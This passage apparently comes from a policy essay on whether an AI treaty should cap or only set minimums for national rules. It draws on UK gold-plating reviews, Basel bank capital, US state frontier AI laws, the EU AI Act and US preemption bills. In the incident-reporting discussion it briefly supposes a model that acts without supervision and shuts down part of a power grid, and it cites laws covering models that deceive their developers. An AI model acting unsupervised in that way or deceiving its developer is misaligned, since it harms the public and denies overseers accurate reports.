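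Real laws fit these categories less neatly. One state may require faster reports and another more detailed ones. A developer that follows the stricter law on each point then has to write a detailed report quickly, which neither state requires.

### What reviews of gold-plating found

Much of the official evidence on states that exceed a common rule comes from Britain, where business groups complained for years that officials "gold-plated" EU directives by adding requirements to them in national law. A 2004 study for the British Chambers of Commerce tried to measure this by counting words. In a sample of 100 directives, the British implementing laws averaged 334% of the length of the directives. Thomas and Lynch-Wood (2008), in *Transposing European Union Law in the United Kingdom*, explain that this measure fails because extra words may clarify a duty or even lighten it.

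The government set up the Davidson Review in 2005 to find out whether the complaints were true. In Thomas and Lynch-Wood's account, the review distinguished gold-plating, which extends a directive's scope, from two related problems. "Double-banking" means leaving an old national law in force alongside a new one on the same subject, which creates duplicate duties within one country. "Regulatory creep" results from unclear guidance or overzealous enforcement.

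The review's 2006 report found over-implementation in ten areas, including food hygiene, waste and consumer sales, but said that its case studies could not support a conclusion about British law as a whole. Overall, it judged that critics had exaggerated the problem, and that many of them were really objecting to the directive itself or blaming the EU for purely British laws. Thomas and Lynch-Wood point out that the review did not compare how strictly different countries enforced their laws, so it could have missed some of the burden.

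One of its findings does help the case for a ceiling. For many businesses operating across Europe, differences between countries' rules mattered more than how strict any one country was. But the review did not estimate what those differences cost.

A later British government promised to end gold-plating. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Gold-Plating Review* (2013) examined 88 proposals for carrying out EU law over eighteen months. Twelve kept British rules that were already stricter than the EU minimum, which departments defended on grounds such as safety, animal welfare and, in some cases, sparing businesses the cost of changing. Only one proposal would have placed a new burden on business, and ministers refused it. The government was not a neutral judge of its own promise, and the review covered only new measures, not existing laws. But its figures suggest that when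 Britain exceeded the minimum in those months, it nearly always did so deliberately, by keeping a rule it already had.

Britain required annual car inspections before it joined the EU, which in 1991 set a minimum of one every two years. The Davidson Review proposed that the definition of gold-plating include older, stricter rules like this one, which would mean a country can gold-plate without passing a new law.

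A more contentious case involved energy certificates for homes on sale. An EU directive required them and let each one last ten years, but the British government wanted a new one for every sale. When critics accused it of gold-plating, it answered that it was "green-plating". The chartered surveyors' professional body took the government to court, and the government agreed to consult again and to accept certificates up to a year old in the meantime. The government had deliberately added protection, and the dispute was over whether it justified the real extra cost. Business groups sometimes support such additions. The Association of Corporate Treasurers defended Britain's stricter approach to one part of the EU's market-abuse rules as "desirable gold plating".

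One official gave a further reason for these additions in evidence to the House of Lords' Select Committee on European Union for its *Twenty-Second Report*, saying that businesses asked the government to add nothing to vague directives but also to make the law clear. A treaty requiring "adequate" testing would put national officials in the same position. More precise drafting would prevent some additions without forbidding any.

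At EU level there are complaints about gold-plating but few measurements of its cost. In 2009 the European Commission attributed up to 32% of the administrative burden from EU law to gold-plating and inefficient national procedures combined, so gold-plating's own share is unknown. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness lists gold-plating among the things that deter digital companies from operating across the EU, but does not estimate the cost to them.

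### Banks above the Basel minimum

Economists have measured the effects of stricter national rules much better in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. The general minimum is 10.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, including a buffer that banks may draw down in bad times. Common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, must make up at least 7 of those 10.5 percentage points. Countries may require more. After the 2008 crisis, Sweden required 12% common equity from its four largest banks, and Switzerland required 19% total capital from its two largest.

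Requiring banks to hold more capital makes loans somewhat more expensive, but banks fail less often. The Basel Committee estimated in 2010 that each additional percentage point of capital would raise interest rates on loans by about 0.13 percentage points. Jihad Dagher and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2016) found that capital of 15% to 23% would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in rich countries. Simon Firestone, Amy Lorenc and Ben Ranish of the US Federal Reserve (2017) compared the costs of capital with the benefits and put the best level between 13% and 26%. If those estimates are right, the extra cost to banks was worthwhile in countries that exceeded the common minimum, and a ceiling at 10.5% would have been a mistake.

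These studies are about how much capital is best, and contain little on the cost of having different rules side by side. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) came closer to studying that cost. Between 1998 and 2007, the British regulator set each bank's capital requirement individually, at or above the Basel minimum of the time, while the British branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement, that bank lent less, and the foreign branches lent more and replaced about a third of the lost loans. British banks therefore lost some business because of the stricter rule, and borrowers could partly avoid its effects by turning to the foreign branches.

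Distrust between countries can turn a graded duty, which a firm meets everywhere by meeting the strictest standard, into a duplicate one, which it must meet separately in each country. This has happened with bank capital. A bank with 12% capital satisfies every country that requires less, but since 2016 the United States has made the largest foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under a local holding company with its own capital. American regulators doubted that foreign parents would rescue their subsidiaries in a crisis. A bank can't count the money it holds there towards its requirements in Frankfurt or Tokyo. The same can happen with AI if a state accepts another's standard for a safety test but insists that the developer repeat the test on its own territory.

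The EU wrote the Basel rules on bank capital into a regulation in 2013. Britain and Sweden had objected to an early draft that would have left them little room to set stricter requirements. The final law fixes most definitions and calculations, which spares banks much duplicate compliance work, but it lets states require additional capital buffers.

### Four frontier laws side by side

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share a template but differ in some details, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027. The EU's counterparts are the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and the voluntary code of practice.

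| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or smaller if the AI Office designates them |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Yes, under the code |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
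| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year, from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

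*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine documents: six American state bills, the EU code, Anthropic's proposed framework and a set of voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Four measures appear in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risk. CSIS attributes this overlap to the small circle of companies, researchers and campaigners who worked on several of the texts at once. A treaty that set these four measures as its minimum would therefore add little for most large developers beyond what they already have to do somewhere. However, one of the nine documents is a vetoed bill, and two others have not become law.

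The reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident. If a developer loses control of a model and a technician is injured, California allows 15 days for the report, as does the EU code if the harm to health is serious, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer that can report any serious incident within a day meets every deadline in the table.

The definition of an incident varies more. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, shuts down part of an electricity grid, hurting nobody but causing $200 million in damage. A developer that signed the EU code has two days to report it. The three American laws probably require no report, because they generally cover only incidents involving death, injury or damage above $1 billion, apart from some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The developer has to check every event against each definition, which takes lawyers'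 time but doesn't require changing the model.

Firms must file duplicate reports because each goes to a different authority, but the reports cost little to prepare. The California law, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. New York and Illinois also require statements about who owns the company.

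Audits cost much more. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that an Illinois auditor must have shown expertise in frontier-model safety and have no financial conflict of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. One such audit a year is a modest expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. If twenty governments copied the rule and each accepted only auditors it had approved, audits would become the most expensive duplicated requirement.

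The American laws also contain a way to prevent duplicate reports. California may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer can then follow that rule instead of reporting separately to California. Illinois has a similar provision, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A treaty could include such a clause, under which a report to one party counts in every party whose own standard it meets. Parties could still set stricter rules, and developers would have less paperwork.

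Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. "National standard" seems the more accurate description of the core duties, while "patchwork" fits the additions, such as audits and whistleblower protections, which New York's law leaves out.

None of the four regimes plainly requires something that another forbids. The most likely conflicts come from other laws. California lets developers black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to obey "any federal or state law", an exception that doesn't mention foreign law. If another country prohibited publication for a reason outside California's list, the developer would face conflicting requirements, though California could fix this by adding two words to its statute.

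National security is a more serious source of conflicting obligations. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. If a similar US order covered a model already on sale in Europe and the Commission asked for access, the developer could not obey both. A treaty ceiling on safety rules would not prevent this, since governments usually exclude national security from such treaties.

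Elsewhere, there are still few binding rules that could conflict. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covered the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no country in the sample legally required model developers to report serious incidents or have their models evaluated. South Korea had put other binding duties on developers, and rules on reporting were out for consultation. For most of these governments, a treaty minimum would mean writing a first law. They could adopt a common form from the start, which is much easier than persuading ministries to give up forms they already use.

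The cost of serving countries with different rules is less clear. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, so separate standards cost little. The second is that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, so the Brussels effect should spread them worldwide. The first view seems right for disclosure and reporting. The second is more plausible for testing and security, where the developer pays once to meet the strictest rule.

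### The $600 billion estimate

The most prominent figure for the cost of differing AI laws comes from CCIA, a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) what the US government would gain through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

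Of the total, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $660 billion a year by then. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP in tax, so he applies that share to each year's gain and adds up the results for the ten years.

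The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate attributes the whole forecast effect of AI to pre-emption. That would make sense only if AI added nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force. Wagener writes only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without pre-emption. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the same method would give $56 billion, and if they held back a hundredth, $5.6 billion. The estimate includes no evidence for any particular share.

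The other $39 billion is savings on government contracts. Wagener expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion over the decade on consultants, accountants and other professional services. He assumes that uniform rules would increase these firms' use of AI by 20%, and multiplies that by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use it. The result is a 3% saving on the $1.3 trillion. The 15% comes from a CCIA study, but the 20% is only an assumption.

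Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at up to $269 billion. The later total is more than twice as high because it uses a forecast in which the annual gain to GDP keeps growing, while the earlier paper added the same $120 billion every year. The increase does not reflect any finding that state laws cost more. Estimated savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because Wagener lowered the productivity figure from 25% to 15%.

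Neither version subtracts the value of the harm that state laws might prevent. Both mention contradictory state rules, but neither includes an example of two laws that contradict each other. Differing laws surely cost American companies something, but the $600 billion figure doesn't help establish how much, and treaty drafters should give it almost no weight.

### Who pays

A frontier treaty could reduce only the compliance costs that come from rules on frontier models. The contractors in CCIA's estimate are consultants and accountants who use AI tools, and most of the state laws it counts deal with uses such as deepfakes. A treaty ceiling on safety tests for frontier models would leave those laws in place.

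The frontier laws were written to spare small companies. California's legislature, for example, said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't need a safety framework, but it still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Such a company must be well funded. California's vetoed 2024 bill covered models above the same computing threshold only if they had cost more than $100 million to train.

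More companies could cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but raising the threshold would take a new law. EU rules already cover models trained with less computing power. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations have to prepare technical documents and a copyright policy.

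Duplicate tests take up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. The twenty tests in the invented example cost $60 million a year, which is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 12% for one that earns $500 million. The case for removing duplicates is therefore strongest for the smallest developers covered by the treaty. Without shared tests or a revenue threshold, differing laws could help the largest companies by keeping new competitors out.

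Small firms that build products on other companies' models have the most serious complaints, and even a single law does not end them. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop about the AI Act with companies and civil society groups. Participants described redundant reporting, conflicting definitions and a disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized firms. The interviews can't show how common or expensive these problems are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study.

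But the AI Act is a single regulation that applies throughout the EU. Much of the overlap these firms described was between the Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data. A treaty ceiling would prevent frontier rules from differing between France and Japan, but a medical software company probably doesn't face such differences now. The company would still have to document the same product separately for its AI regulator and its medical regulator.

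## Does a fixed rule leave protection too weak?

A fixed rule would not weaken protection if it were so strict that no government wanted to exceed it. Critics think this seldom happens, and that a fixed rule usually blocks laws that people later turn out to need. The best tests of that criticism for AI are the EU's AI Act and a series of proposals in the US Congress. In both, the worst losses of protection occur where the fixed rule blocks other laws on a subject but imposes no duty of its own.

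### Why a ceiling's mistakes last longer

A floor stops a state from doing too little, and a ceiling stops it from doing too much. The American law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that the two differ in kind. He was writing when federal agencies had begun to claim that their safety rules displaced state law, including people's right to sue over dangerous products.

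When Congress or an agency sets a federal floor, the fifty state legislatures and their courts can still require more. If the floor turns out to be too low, a state can pass a stricter law, or a jury can award damages to someone the federal rule failed to protect. Evidence from that trial may then persuade the federal regulator to act. A ceiling, which Buzbee called a "unitary federal choice", is normally also the minimum and rules out these corrections. The rule may fit some places badly or become outdated, but only the institution that made it can change it, and an industry that wants it weak has only that institution to persuade.

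The theory is most convincing where a rule that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, as with a rule meant to stop a model from helping someone spread a disease. For a reporting form, the two mistakes seem about equally bad.

### How far the AI Act's ceiling reaches

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, an internal-market article that gives states no general permission to set stricter rules. Some of the Act's rules on police use of biometric data rest instead on Article 16, which covers data protection. Under recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorizes it. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but the European Court of Justice uses them to interpret the articles. In 2002, the Court ruled on less evidence that states could not exceed the level of protection set by the Product Liability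 Directive.

The Act's duties are much narrower than that. It bans a short list of practices, regulates high-risk uses such as credit scoring in detail, requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. Companies have almost no duties under the Act for most of the others.

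Suppose Denmark wanted dating apps to explain how their software ranks people. The Act doesn't require this, because it isn't a high-risk use. If the ceiling covers only the matters the Act regulates, Denmark may pass its law. If it covers AI systems as a whole, as recital 1 suggests, only the EU may impose the duty, and it hasn't done so. The broader interpretation has a precedent in *VTB-VAB*, in which the Court stopped Belgium from banning a sales practice that wasn't on the EU's own list of banned practices.

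*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, favours the broad interpretation. It argues that the Act fills nearly all of the field of AI policy but puts substantive obligations on only a fraction of AI systems, so it deregulates far more than it regulates. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the Commission's first draft might block legitimate national policies in this way.

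*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* acknowledges that the EU wrote the Act to prevent fragmentation and that displacing national law was therefore intended. It does not criticize harmonization, by its own account, but objects that people debate the Act as a list of safety requirements and overlook its main purpose, which is to strengthen the internal market.

This explains the ceiling, but the gaps can still do harm. An undivided market may well be worth more than a Danish rule on dating apps, but legislators probably did not weigh every use they left off the high-risk list. Where the Act has a gap, other law usually still applies. Danish criminal and contract law and EU law on personal data apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation. Under Article 82, a national authority can act against a high-risk system that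 meets every requirement but still endangers people.

For frontier models, it is unclear whether member states can regulate work done before release. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, while recital 1 rules out national restrictions on development. A member state that wanted to license large training runs could argue that, because of the exclusion, the Act does not cover them. The Commission could answer that the recital rules out such a license, though the recital mentions AI systems and not models. If the Commission won, a dangerous model that its developer kept in-house might not be subject to any AI-specific rule, either EU or national.

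A fixed rule can also restrict national laws before its own duties take effect. The EU has postponed most high-risk duties until December 2027 but has not restored states' freedom to set their own rules in the meantime. A government that wanted its own rules for credit-scoring software in early 2027 could therefore be blocked before companies owed any of the duties that are supposed to justify the restriction.

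### Openings for workers and against face recognition

The Act explicitly allows stricter national law in a few places. Article 2(11) lets states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and encourage collective agreements that do so. Spain, for example, has required employers since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect pay, hiring or dismissal reach their results.

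The other openings concern remote biometric identification, which mostly means recognizing faces in camera footage. Article 5 bans police from using it in public in real time, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Under Article 5(5), the exceptions apply only in states that pass a law to use them, and states may adopt more restrictive laws. Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage for a suspect need permission from a judge or an authority whose decision is binding, within 48 hours at the latest. States may be stricter here too.

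These openings follow old divisions of power between the EU and its member states. The EU treaties leave policing largely to the states and provide only for minimum rules in much of social policy. None was written for a danger legislators had not foreseen, and none helps a government that is worried about frontier models.

### Italy tests the limit

In September 2025 Italy became the first EU country to pass its own comprehensive AI law, Law 132. In its November 2024 comments on the draft, the Commission wanted Italy to use the AI Act's definitions and questioned provisions that overlapped with the Act or went beyond it, including a labelling rule for AI-generated content and limits on how professionals may use AI.

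The Italian parliament dropped the labelling rule and amended Article 3 so that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. But it kept the limits on lawyers, accountants and others in the "intellectual professions". They may use AI only for supporting tasks, their own work must predominate, and they must tell clients which systems they use. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, and judges must interpret the law and weigh the evidence themselves.

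A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot isn't using a high-risk system, so the Italian limit looks like a restriction on use that the AI Act doesn't authorize. Italy can answer that it is regulating lawyers, whose professional duties the EU never took over. That answer is somewhat persuasive, but the rule applies only when the lawyer uses AI. The sentence in Article 3 doesn't settle the question, because a professional who breaks the rule presumably still faces discipline.

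The Commission got the labelling rule removed without going to court, and Italians lost little because the AI Act has its own labelling duties. The Act has no duty that could replace the limits on professionals, however, so clients would lose that protection altogether if a court struck the limits down.

### From a ten-year ban to a narrower bill

The American proposals started with a far broader ceiling than the EU's and very little protection beneath it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Hung (2026) points out that the ban would have removed existing laws and prevented new ones, whatever their aim, with no substitute oversight. It spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. Its supporters later turned it into a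 condition on federal broadband money, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

Supporters tried again that December with the annual defence bill, until House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that it "wasn't the best place" (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which created the task force that later moved against Colorado. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws, though the White House promised not to target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children (Los Angeles Times, *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, 2026).

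A president can't repeal a state law by order, and state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But White House pressure can work without legal force. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it considered the state's frontier AI bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

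In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, told it not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

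By then Congress had a more serious proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had published a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. They introduced a narrower version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July.

| Proposal | What states could no longer regulate | What federal law would require instead | Duration of the bar |
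|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | No general safety duties | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | The development of any AI model | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from large frontier developers | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus federal emergency orders | Permanent |
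| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stronger state laws would stand | More incident reporting, plus duties on AI that helps build AI | Not applicable |

### What the June draft would have removed

The most useful critique of the June draft is by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, because he liked most of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that passing it would do more harm than good.

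Bullock gives the strongest reason to expect better protection from a central rule. California's law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, but nobody can require the framework to be good, and xAI complies with a document that describes its practices only in superficial, general terms. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. The federal government could set minimum standards for the frameworks and license the auditors, and it has far more experts than any state.

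The draft would also have allowed heavier penalties. State laws cap a fine at $1 million to $3 million, while the draft allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP. A developer that withheld its framework for thirty days could have owed $30 million.

None of these benefits requires a ceiling, since Congress could license auditors without overriding state law. Republican support depended on the ceiling. Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override of state laws. In return, he accepted federal duties that the moratorium had lacked.

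Bullock objects to how much state law the draft removed. It barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, and it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. No earlier statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not merely what it mentions, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. Similarly, a state law that protects children from a chatbot could be struck down if companies can obey it only by retraining the model.

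Texas prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden that prohibition, although the draft had no child-safety provisions of its own. The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists laws on such material among those the draft would preserve. Both can be right, because the draft would preserve a general ban on possessing or selling the material but override the Texan ban on developing a system to produce it.

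A clearer example from the sponsors' list is California's requirement that large AI companies put a watermark on generated images, audio and video. The draft would have removed part of that law and asked a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead. It would also have ended California's requirement that developers summarize their training data, replacing it with disclosures from frontier developers only. The sponsors defended this as relief for startups and open-source developers. That is a fair reason to exempt small firms from a federal duty, but a weak one for stopping California from imposing its own.

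The sponsors had better arguments for the frontier rules themselves. The draft took its main duties from the leading state laws, and it let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue developers. The sponsors argued that with several enforcers behind one standard, a passive federal government couldn't make the law useless. They also argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. However, according to Broadband Breakfast, the duties would have expired with the bar, so if Congress did nothing, states would get their powers back but the federal audits would end.

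Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet written. As models become more dangerous, he expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have stopped them. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year bar. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported a complaint from Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the bar turned a floor into a ceiling. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI offered a more useful test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

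### What Section 9(b) covers

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing Steinhauser's test. Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". States keep their laws on AI use, the protection of minors and state purchasing, along with laws that don't target AI developers.

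The federal duties in those areas are substantive. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model. Those with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, need a licensed verifier that can examine their work at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

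According to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Bullock called the new bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still wanted some flaws fixed. The bill both narrowed the override and strengthened the duties, so we can't tell from his change of mind which mattered more to him. But he had written about the June draft that it would be a very reasonable compromise to remove only the state frontier laws in exchange for strong federal versions of them.

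Whistleblower protection shows why a narrow ceiling helps. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving employees no way to report violations. The criticism is fair, but whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas in Section 9, so California's protections for employees would probably survive. If the ceiling had covered all rules about AI development, employees everywhere could have lost protection because of the same omission.

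The ceiling matches the duties less closely than the sponsors' summary suggests. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) imposes duties only on frontier developers, but Section 9(d) defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from those who only deploy one. The area of incident reporting includes any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model".

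A small company might train its own model to suggest drug doses, using far less than 10^26 operations. If a state ordered developers of medical AI to report errors that injure patients, the company could argue that Section 9(b) voids the order, even though the federal act would not require it to file reports either. ARI warned of this risk for laws that protect patients and consumers. A court might avoid this result by relying on the heading, which mentions only "frontier AI" incidents, but limiting Section 9(b) to developers that have duties under the bill would be simpler.

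Prior approval is another gap. Section 9 seems to stop states from requiring developers to get certification or other approval before they train or release a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill creates no federal approval requirement in its place. Developers would decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, subject to emergency orders and, for the largest developers, outside assessment. This may be a deliberate choice, as opponents of licensing would say. If so, the ceiling works as a ban on licensing, and legislators should debate it as one.

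The bill's protection would also weaken as AI development takes less computation. According to the sponsors' summary, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the computing threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would then owe no federal incident reports, and no state could require them. States might still be able to demand safety frameworks from such developers, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model.

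Finally, the override would start at once, while ARI expects the market in licensed verifiers to take years to develop. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. That would add little work for developers, who already have to prepare for those laws. The July bill also no longer includes the three-year limit, so the mistakes in Section 9 would last until Congress passed another law.

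In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors' general defence was that developers need one clear standard and that Congress must act before the technology outpaces it. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why a maker of dosing software should be exempt from state reporting.

### Trahan moves to a floor

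Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 in the November 2026 midterms, which changed the bargaining over the bill. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new ones. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

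Trahan dropped the ceiling once her party needed fewer Republican votes, which suggests the ceiling was a concession to win them. It may return, though. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so she will have to introduce the bill again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and the president can veto a bill that passes. Keith reports that no speaker at the panel in Washington on 1 December expected a comprehensive law within a year, though the industry's representative, Matt Schruers, foresaw some federal movement.

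Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He argued that such a law would need no explicit ceiling because courts could resolve direct contradictions under the ordinary rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. That rule would deal with conflicting duties but not with duplicate audits.

### Tying the ceiling to the duty

American law on medical devices shows how a ceiling on state rules can apply only where specific federal requirements exist. In 1976 Congress barred states from setting requirements for devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them. When Lora Lohr sued Medtronic over a failed pacemaker, the company argued that the 1976 law barred her suit. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed the pacemaker onto the market because it resembled an older device, after a type of review that averaged about 20 hours. In *Medtronic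 v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue, largely because the agency had set no specific requirements for the pacemaker's design.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst in Riegel's artery. The agency had approved the device after its full review, which took about 1,200 hours on average. This time the Court held that the ceiling barred the claim, and Riegel went without compensation. So the manufacturer escaped state law only where a federal agency had examined the device and set requirements for it. A ceiling that matches its duties can still leave people worse off when those duties prove inadequate, but someone has at least considered the danger beforehand.

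ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes the same principle for frontier AI. Under its proposal, Congress would override state law only on the specific function it takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and only if the federal rules are strong. Any ambiguity would favour the states. This seems right, and it goes further than Section 9 because it makes preemption depend on the quality of the federal duty as well as its subject. The moratorium fails on both quality and scope. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on quality and has a few gaps in scope that better drafting could close. The AI Act has substantial duties for high-risk systems, but on the broad interpretation its ceiling extends far beyond them.

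### What a treaty could borrow

Treaty drafters can leave much more national law in place by wording the ceiling narrowly. Suppose a treaty requires developers to report fatal accidents within 72 hours, and its ceiling bars stricter national rules on "the reporting of AI incidents". A party could not then require developers to report the theft of a model, even though the treaty has no rule on theft. If the ceiling covered only "the deadline for reports that this treaty requires", a party could require reports of theft but still couldn't shorten the 72-hour deadline to 24. Developers would still get the uniform deadline they want.

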